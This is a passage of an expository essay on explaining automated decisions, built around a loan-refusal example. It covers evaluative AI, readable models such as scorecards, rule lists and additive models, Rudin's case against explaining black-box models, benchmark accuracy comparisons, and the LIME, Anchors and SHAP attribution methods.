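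Grice's maxims also assume that the speakers are cooperating. In a dispute, the lender may prefer to be brief and vague, and the applicant has reason to doubt what it says. People take such motives into account. Dodd and Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident that took some false details for granted. Participants later remembered those details as facts if the account came from a bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Applicants may well discount a lender's letter in the same way. An explanation from a computer program could more easily seem neutral, even though the lender chose the program.

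The review covers disagreement. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements people make while explaining support a claim, so explaining already includes some arguing. Douglas Walton proposed formal rules for explanatory dialogues, and Arioua and Croitoru extended them so that a listener can challenge a claim, switch to arguing about it, and then return to the explanation. Under such rules, an applicant could dispute the income the lender recorded, and the lender would have to support the figure. But the rules bind only parties who agree to follow them, and a lender that expects to lose the argument has little reason to agree.

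### Evidence for and against a decision

In a later paper, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) criticizes contrastive explanation itself as persuasion, objecting that systems that use it recommend an answer and then give only the evidence for it and against the alternatives. Miller compares these systems to a friend called Bluster, who always says what the right decision is and defends it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence, an approach the paper calls "evaluative AI" or hypothesis-driven support.

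The paper's example is a doctor diagnosing a skin lesion. The system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing among them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

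Miller keeps the findings of the earlier review because evidence, like explanations, can be contrastive, selective, causal and interactive. The proposal is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by an accountable person who has time to think. Miller concedes that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. People may also ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and weighing it takes more effort than accepting an answer.

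Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that can put a number on each piece of evidence. The weight of evidence that a feature x gives a hypothesis h is:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 30% of a lender's past borrowers who repaid had been in their job for less than three years, compared with 60% of those who did not repay. A short time in the job then has a weight of log(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69, for the hypothesis "this applicant will repay". If 80% of those who repaid and 40% of the others had debts below 10,000 euros, a debt of 6,000 euros has a weight of log(0.8/0.4), or about +0.69. If the two features are independent, the weights add up and cancel out. A loan officer who saw both weights would know that the case was close, which a bare "refuse"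 does not show.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Each person saw 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges without a prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price range |
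|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The group that saw evidence for every price range had the best Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, and took no longer than the others. But part of the advantage comes from how often the model was wrong. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a better model, showing all the evidence would reduce these two kinds of error overall only while the model's accuracy was below about 76%. Above that, the cases in which people wrongly depart from the model would outweigh those in which they wrongly follow it. The evidence also misled people about one expensive house. It all favoured "medium", and in a follow-up study in which people wrote down their reasons, everyone who saw it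 chose "medium".

Other tests have been less favourable. In a behavioural experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy, but also measured how much evidence people required before saying yes.

Benk and Miller had 290 participants judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with AI assistance that was right 70% of the time. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they say yes. One person might spot 50% of the real themes and wrongly accept 10% of the false ones, while another spots 69% and wrongly accepts 22%. Both are about equally good at telling real themes from false ones,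 but the second needs less evidence to say yes.

People required less evidence when they received AI recommendations. Compared with a group without AI help, the measure of required evidence fell by 0.19 with a plain recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. With evidence but no recommendation, it fell by 0.09. That change was not statistically significant, but the evidence may still have had an effect, and 0.09 is not far from 0.19. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at them, but their knowledge did not change how much evidence they required. The group without recommendations was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for plain recommendations.

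A word puzzle is very different from a loan decision, but the result is a reason for caution about showing employees the classifier's recommendation when they review a refusal, especially with a persuasive explanation. So far, there is better evidence that hypothesis-driven support keeps reviewers' judgement independent than that it makes them more accurate.

Miller designed the approach for the decision-maker. An applicant would benefit directly only if the lender shared the evidence on both sides and the recorded figures behind it.

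## Models that can be read directly

A lender whose classifier is simple enough to read does not need a separate method to explain it. Molnar's handbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* is a widely used guide to readable models and to ways of explaining opaque ones. It opens with the goals of interpretability and an overview of methods, then covers each main kind of readable model. Most of the rest is about post hoc methods, with fifteen chapters on model-agnostic ones. The third edition, published in 2025, adds boxes of tips and warnings about interpreting results.

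*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), by Molnar and colleagues, warns against using a complicated model when a readable one predicts about as well. It recommends starting with linear regression or a decision tree, moving gradually to more flexible models, and measuring the gain. The chapter *White-box models* in Ajay Thampi's handbook *Interpretable AI* covers linear regression, decision trees and additive models, but not decision rules.

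The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further than either handbook in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in a journal in 2019). She argues that decisions with serious consequences should rest on readable models rather than opaque ones with explanations attached.

### Weighted sums

Linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a fixed starting number. For people who have been in their job for less than three years, the loan score is a linear model: 10 + income + 3 × years − 3 × debt. Each weight is the change in the score when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

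Logistic regression converts a weighted sum, z, into a probability:

P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights then act on the odds. Suppose a score of 50 means odds of 4 to 1 that the borrower will repay, or 80%, and the odds double with every 12 points. An applicant with 38 points has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Another 12 points would raise the probability by 13 percentage points, and the next 12 by only 9. A thousand euros of debt always lowers the score by three points, but how much it lowers the probability of repayment depends on the rest of the applicant's file.

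Weights are harder to interpret when features rise and fall together. Rudin points out that models with very different weights can then predict equally well. If older applicants have usually been in their jobs longer, the algorithm could give most of the points to either age or years in the job and make almost the same predictions.

### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with this tree:

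- Under three years in the job: approve if the debt is 3,000 euros or less, otherwise refuse.
- Three years or more in the job: approve if the debt is 7,000 euros or less, otherwise refuse.

The applicant with two years in the job and a debt of 6,000 reaches "refuse" after two questions, and those two answers fully explain the decision. The tree can easily apply different debt limits to different groups, but it is bad at trading one feature off against another. Someone with the same debt and job history but an income of 100,000 would score 98 under the formula, and the tree would still refuse them. Adding questions about income would help, but a tree needs many questions to imitate a weighted sum closely. *(Decision, Classification, Regression, Prediction) Trees in Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), a statistician's notebook entry, calls trees highly interpretable and able to approximate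 almost anything, but its author cannot think of a system for which a tree is plausibly the true model.

Ordinary algorithms build trees greedily, choosing the best first question, then the best second one, without going back. According to Rudin, the result can have 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate. Newer algorithms search for the model that minimises this sum:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

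If λ, the penalty for each added condition, is 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only when it cuts the error on past cases by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because there are so many possible models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared one such algorithm, GOSDT, with ordinary decision trees. GOSDT produced smaller trees that predicted almost as well, but took about 100 times as long to train.

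A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the case decides it. Rudin's main example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida, in under a minute:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
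3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can see that this list predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, and can object to that.

### Scorecards

A scorecard is a weighted sum with whole-number points and few enough items to add up by hand. Rudin gives a five-item card that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. Among other things, it adds a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. An algorithm chose the items and points on this card, though doctors have written hundreds of scorecards without one. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is an easier way to make a scorecard, but it tends to make the card less accurate.

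The loan score also fits on a card:

| Item | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 10 | 10 |
| Income | +1 per thousand euros | +40 |
| Years in job | +3 per year | +6 |
| Debt, if under three years in the job | −3 per thousand euros | −18 |
| Debt, if three years or more in the job | −2 per thousand euros | Does not apply |
| Total | 50 needed | 38 |

Debt takes up two lines because its effect depends on years in the job, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction also makes the line for years misleading, because the card doesn't show the total effect of an extra year. A third year in the job would be worth 9 points to this applicant (3 for the year and 6 fewer lost to the debt), 23 to someone with a debt of 20,000 and only 3 to someone with no debt.

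The lender could print two cards, one for people with under three years in their job and one for everybody else. Each card would have a single line for debt, and each applicant would need only one card. But the number of cards doubles with every further yes-or-no condition that changes the other weights, so ten such conditions would require 1,024 cards.

### A curve for each feature

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

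score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

To read an additive model, a person finds the applicant's income on the income chart, notes the points, does the same for every other feature, and adds up the points. A curve can show that income matters a great deal up to 50,000 euros and hardly at all above that. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey with the same title as Molnar's handbook, explains that every scorecard is a linear model and every linear model is an additive model whose curves are straight lines.

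The best-known recent version is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It builds each curve from many small decision trees that each use only one feature, and it can add terms for selected pairs of features. Without a pair term, a model of the loan score would have to use the same debt curve for everybody, which would be wrong for at least one group. With a term for debt and time in the job, the model can deduct three points per thousand of debt from everyone, then add one point per thousand back for people with at least three years in their job.

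Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that EBMs look for these pairs in the errors left after fitting the single-feature curves, so they can miss two features that predict little separately but a lot together.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin first objects that post hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that always matched the model would be a readable version of it, and the lender could use that instead. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust it. That conclusion is too strong, because a lender can check for each applicant whether the explanation and the model give the same output. It is much harder to check whether they reach that output for the same reasons.

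Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

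Data-entry mistakes are also more likely with complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, and errors are independent, about 73% of forms have at least one, compared with 3% for the three-feature loan score.

People also need to know what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A loan officer who can read the lender's formula will see that it does not account for an applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job.

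Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger one would ban an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Companies have little reason to follow either rule voluntarily, because a model short enough to write in three lines is hard to sell.

### The Rashomon set

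Why should a readable model ever be as accurate as one with thousands of parameters? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε }

Suppose the best model misclassifies 5% of applicants and ε is one percentage point. The set then contains every model, whatever its form, that misclassifies 6% or fewer. Past records are often too limited to show which of many such models is best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

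Rudin acknowledges that this is an argument from likelihood. It does not guarantee that a readable model exists for a particular problem, or that anyone can find it. Very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which Rudin takes as indirect evidence that the set of accurate models is often large.

When many models are equally accurate, learning is also unstable, because a small change in the records can produce a completely different decision tree. Critics count this against decision trees, but Rudin sees it as an advantage, since experts can choose the most sensible model. The choice is less reassuring for the people affected, because two equally accurate models may disagree about the same applicant.

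### The evidence on accuracy

Researchers have long had evidence against the old belief that readable models predict worse. *General Pitfalls* cites a study by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones on a standard collection of datasets.

Reading a model can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. In the 1990s, a rule-learning program for predicting deaths from pneumonia produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals treated these patients as emergencies and gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a later additive model that showed the same pattern in a form doctors could see and remove. It was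 about as accurate as opaque models. Testing alone would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care.

On the Broward County data, the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. This is strong evidence that courts do not need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin also cites comparisons in which readable and standard machine-learning models predicted reoffending about equally well. Such ties may partly reflect how hard the task is, since a complicated model can gain little when the records contain little information about the outcome. Krishnamoorthy lists recidivism and credit-card default among the datasets on which models of every kind do relatively badly.

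In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed as well as opaque ones on the contest data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

Larger comparisons have followed. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) report average accuracy on four collections of datasets. The table below shows two readable models and two opaque ones. CatBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on a huge number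 of artificial tables. It takes the lender's past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training.

| Collection (number of datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

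The EBM is within two percentage points of CatBoost on every collection and very slightly ahead on one. Logistic regression is four to nine points behind CatBoost. TabICLv2 beats the EBM by one to five points. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 past cases per dataset, so the gaps could be different for a lender with a million past loans.

Other rankings show the same order. When *TabArena* (2025) first ranked methods for tabular data, neural networks and combinations of trees led, and linear models were near the bottom. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives newer results for TabArena's 38 classification datasets as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A tuned EBM has 1,268 points and XGBoost, another tree combination, has 1,340, so XGBoost should win about 60% of the time. The leading foundation model, LimiX-2, has 1,929 and should beat the EBM about 98% of the time.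 Elo ratings measure how often a method wins, but the winning margin may be tiny.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), on a measure where 1 is perfect, logistic regression scores 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716 on one dataset, but 0.358 and 0.974 on another. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM that screens for heart disease scores 0.843, and CatBoost and a foundation model both score 0.844. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, and the foundation model took over 19 minutes.

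There is also no reliable way to pick the best readable model in advance. Billa and colleagues compared seven readable classifiers on 79 datasets. The EBM did slightly better than the rest and naive Bayes did clearly worse, but the other five had overlapping results. Dataset characteristics, such as the number of features or past cases, did not predict which classifier would do best.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up well when additive models are compared with combinations of trees, but less well for logistic regression. Foundation models have reopened an accuracy gap since Rudin wrote. A gap of one percentage point means ten more wrong decisions per thousand applicants.

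Rudin replies that analysts who can read a model notice faults in the data and correct them. Benchmarks cannot test this benefit because they compare algorithms on fixed data. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it much more. The improved data would presumably help an opaque model too, but analysts using only an opaque model might never have found the faults.

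### Objections to relying on readable models

**Images and text.** A scorecard with one line per pixel would be useless, and deep neural networks are far more accurate on pictures. Rudin proposes building some of the reasoning into the network. One design classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with typical parts from training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It is roughly as accurate as the networks it is based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but still has to trust its similarity scores.

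**Length.** A model in a readable form can still be too long to read. Krishnamoorthy counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect in models for 24 real datasets.

| Model | AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (combination of trees) | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost (combination of trees) | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit (weighted sum of rules and features) | 0.900 | 133 |

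An EBM's parts are easier to read than those of other models because they belong to curves that a person can take in at a glance. But the most accurate readable model has more parts than one of the opaque models. Reducing the number of parts to 133 lowers AUC by about one point, and few applicants would read even 133 rules.

Rudin answers that a long model's decisions can still have short explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". To explain a refusal, it needs to show the applicant only one condition that applies. That condition is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but it may not be enough to contest it. An applicant who proves that the record behind that condition is wrong may still be refused because a second one applies. To know whether a correction would change the decision,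 the applicant needs to see every condition that applies.

**Opaque features.** Rudin's claim about accuracy applies only to data with meaningful features. A lender could use a formula with just two inputs, income and a credit bureau's score, and the applicant would still not know how the bureau calculated that score. Algorithms can also create features that nobody would recognise. One version of Krishnamoorthy's method includes the products and differences of pairs of features as new features. This improves prediction, but an applicant could then be given points for income multiplied by age.

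It can be unclear how a readable model got its weights. Eisenberg and colleagues propose a method that fits a separate linear model for each person and comes within 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points of TabICLv2. Applicants could add up their own points exactly, but a foundation model chooses the past cases used to set those weights, and the weights do not show how it chose them. Two applicants may also get different weights, so neither can use the other's case to check for equal treatment.

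**Secrecy.** According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Short formulas are easy to reconstruct. If the lender returned scores for test applications, someone could use four well-chosen applications to work out every weight that applies to people with under three years in the job. Companies that want to keep a model secret therefore have a reason to make it more complicated than necessary.

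Companies also argue that secrecy prevents people from gaming the system. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the person becomes a better borrower. That is a good aim, but it is hard to achieve with features that borrowers can game, such as the debt ratio. Even so, a lender with a short formula cannot both show applicants how it scored them and keep the formula secret, because applicants who see that a debt of 6,000 euros lowered their score by 18 points know one of the weights.

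## Scoring how much each feature mattered

A lender that uses an opaque classifier has no scorecard to show a refused applicant, but it can produce a feature attribution, which assigns a number to each feature. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, often produce similar-looking short bar charts, but their numbers measure different things.

### LIME: a straight line near one case

LIME is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it on the assumption that a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum in the small area around one case, even if it does not do so overall. The method takes four steps:

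1. Make many variations of the case and record the model's output for each.
2. Weight each variation by how close it is to the original case.
3. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the closest variations count most.
4. Read the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

For a text, LIME makes variations by removing words, and for an image, by greying out patches. For a file of numbers, a program can add small random amounts to each figure. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

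L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to limit g to a fixed number of features. L is the weighted error over all the variations z:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the variation and the original case x. The setting σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance, and so how large the neighbourhood is.

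Suppose a program varies only the loan applicant's years in the job, leaves income at 40 and debt at 6, and sets σ to two years:

| Years in job | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 32 | 35 | 38 | 47 | 50 |
| Weight | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The best-fitting line rises by about 5 points per year. In the formula, each year adds 3 points, with a single jump of 6 points at three years, when debt starts to lower the score less. The line spreads that jump over the whole range. If the program had varied the time in the job by less than a year, it would have found exactly 3 points per year. The applicant is 12 points short and would reach 50 after two years, but the wait would be four years at 3 points per year and nearly two and a half at 5.

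Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variations and telling the user the result. In the example, the line gives about 40 points at two years, while the true score is 38.

LIME can help developers find faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will fail on other data and can correct the training data.

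### Anchors: a rule instead of numbers

The team behind LIME also developed Anchors, which returns a rule called an anchor. This is a set of conditions that the case meets and that nearly always lead to the same output, whatever the other features are. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presents an early version, which looks for the shortest rule with high precision (the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same output). *MAnchors* (2025) describes the later version, which looks for the rule with the widest coverage (the share of all cases that fit it) among those that very probably reach a required precision. *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives a four-word anchor for a favourable restaurant review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

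There are too many possible rules to test them all, so the algorithm described in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) adds one condition at a time to the most promising rules so far and estimates precision from samples.

For the loan, the algorithm might first find "income of 40,000 or less and under three years in the job". If the lender's model refuses 480 of 500 sampled cases that fit, the precision is 96%. Adding "debt of 3,000 or more" raises it to 100%, because nobody who meets all three conditions can reach 50 points. The applicant learns from this rule that correcting the recorded debt from 6,000 to 4,000 would not be enough. The rule does not cover a debt of 2,000, so it does not show what would happen then. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME and Anchors can at most reveal an error somewhere near the applicant.

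### Shapley values: dividing the gap between two scores

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the contributors. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference case's score among the features in the same way.

Take as the reference a person with an income of 50, a debt of 2 and 6 years in the job, who scores 74. The applicant's 38 is 36 points lower. To divide the gap, one swaps the applicant's figures into the reference case in every possible combination:

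| Figures taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| Income | 64 |
| Debt | 66 |
| Years | 60 |
| Income and debt | 56 |
| Income and years | 50 |
| Debt and years | 48 |
| All three | 38 |

Swapping in the income always lowers the score by 10 points. Swapping in the debt lowers it by 8 points if the case still has 6 years in the job, and by 12 if it already has 2, because each thousand of debt then takes off 3 points instead of 2. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which one could make the swaps. Debt comes before years in half of these orders, so its value is −10. Swapping in the years lowers the score by 14 or 18 points, again in half of the orders each, so the value for years is −16. The three values, −10, −10 and −16, add up to −36.

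The general formula for feature i, out of n features, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S come from the applicant. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the total that has four properties, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists:

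- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a slightly different list of properties. One is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's share must not fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all the listed properties, so LIME with its usual settings violates at least one.

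Despite the uniqueness proof, the values do not reliably show what would happen if a record changed. If the applicant's debt were 2,000 instead of 6,000, the formula would raise the score from 38 to 50, an approval. But an applicant who sees −10 for debt might expect a score of only 48, which is still a refusal. The attribution is too small because the extra debt lowers this applicant's score by 12 points, and the attribution averages that with the 8 points it would take from someone who had been in the job for six years. An applicant who could prove that the debt was 2,000 might therefore drop a challenge that ought to succeed.

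### A second reference, a second explanation

The same applicant can also be compared with someone who has an income of 40, no debt and 3 years in the job, and who scores 59, which is 21 points higher. Their incomes are the same, so swapping income changes nothing. Swapping in the applicant's debt alone gives a score of 47, swapping in years alone gives 56, and swapping in both gives 38. Debt therefore lowers the score by 12 points if it is swapped first and 18 if it is swapped second, while years in the job lower it by 3 if swapped first and 9 if swapped second.

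| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the reference with 74 points | −10 | −10 | −16 | −36 |
| Against the reference with 59 points | 0 | −15 | −6 | −21 |

The applicant, the model and the method are the same, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from time in the job to debt. Neither explanation is wrong, because each compares the applicant with a different higher-scoring person. That person, the reference, works like the "foil" in Miller's account of everyday explanation.

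The choice matters for finding errors. Like the comparison with the colleague, the second explanation would hide the mistake if the lender had recorded too low an income, because it gives income a share of zero.

For images, a black picture can serve as the reference, although even that is debatable. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes its references from applicants who passed, which suits a refused applicant's question better than an average of all applicants. It acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not settle which passing applicants to use. A lender that sends out attributions should at least describe the reference it used.

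How developers record a feature also affects its importance score. In a hypothetical lending case, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that age's score falls when the explanation uses age brackets instead of exact ages.

### How SHAP estimates the values

SHAP normally uses many references, drawn from a set of past cases called the background data. The value v(S) is then the model's average output when the features in S come from the applicant and the rest from the background. If the background were only the two people above, the average score would be 66.5 and the shares would be the averages of the two rows: −5 for income, −12.5 for debt and −11 for years.

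Three features have only eight combinations, but the number doubles with each new feature, so 20 features have over a million. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Faster algorithms exist for particular kinds of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees. Grouping features also reduces the number of combinations. The credit study above uses six groups, which need only 64 model evaluations per reference.

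For other models, Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP. It samples some of the combinations, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. A combination of s features out of n gets the weight:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

C(n, s) is the number of combinations of size s. With 20 features, a combination of one feature gets nearly 50,000 times as much weight as a combination of ten. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the program uses every combination with these weights, and holds the totals for no features and all features fixed, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

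In the loan example with the first reference, all six mixed combinations have the same weight, and the fit returns −10, −10 and −16. The fit is exact for two of those combinations and two points off for the other four. It predicts 64 points for the reference person with the applicant's debt, whose actual score is 66. No set of three fixed shares can reproduce the formula, because the number of points lost for debt depends on years in the job.

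### Summaries of the whole model

Two older methods describe a model across all cases. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every case, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. Silva (2025) teaches partial dependence alongside LIME and SHAP in *Black-box Model Interpretation*.

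These summaries are useful to a lender's analysts or a regulator, but they can be wrong for every individual. If half of all applicants have been in their jobs for under three years, the partial dependence curve for debt falls by 2.5 points per thousand euros, but the formula deducts 3 points from some applicants and 2 from the others.

### Correlated features

To leave a feature out of a combination, SHAP has to replace its value. The marginal version draws replacement values from the background data without regard to the features that are kept. This can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's output for them affects the explanation. The conditional version draws only values that are plausible given the kept features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way but estimated it by assuming that features are independent. *Statistical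 Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* reports that the most common software uses the marginal version.

The conditional version, however, can give a share to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's rent, which the formula does not use, and rent rises with income so regularly that either can be calculated from the other. The two features then split income's share equally, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that rent counted against the application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which completely irrelevant features received large shares in this way. For contesting a decision, the marginal version is safer on this point, because it never gives a share to an ignored feature.

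Correlation also makes attributions unstable when a lender retrains its model, because equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two equally good models use the features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must differ between them, so it is not stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

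Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. This is good advice for a developer who wants to know which features matter in general, but it is less suitable for a refused applicant, because the average does not describe the one model that made the decision, unless the lender decides with all of them.

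*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model whose predictions agreed and found that their attributions still differed. A lender could therefore replace its classifier and refuse the same people, but give them different reasons.

### Random samples

LIME samples random variations of a case and KernelSHAP samples random combinations of features, so two runs on the same case can give different scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this sampling noise from variation caused by the choice of background data and by model training. More samples reduce the noise but take more computing time. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers a stronger method for neural networks, which computes provable upper and lower bounds on the exact values.

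More sampling cannot remove the other two sources, because changing the background data changes the quantity SHAP computes, and retraining produces a different model.

### When methods disagree

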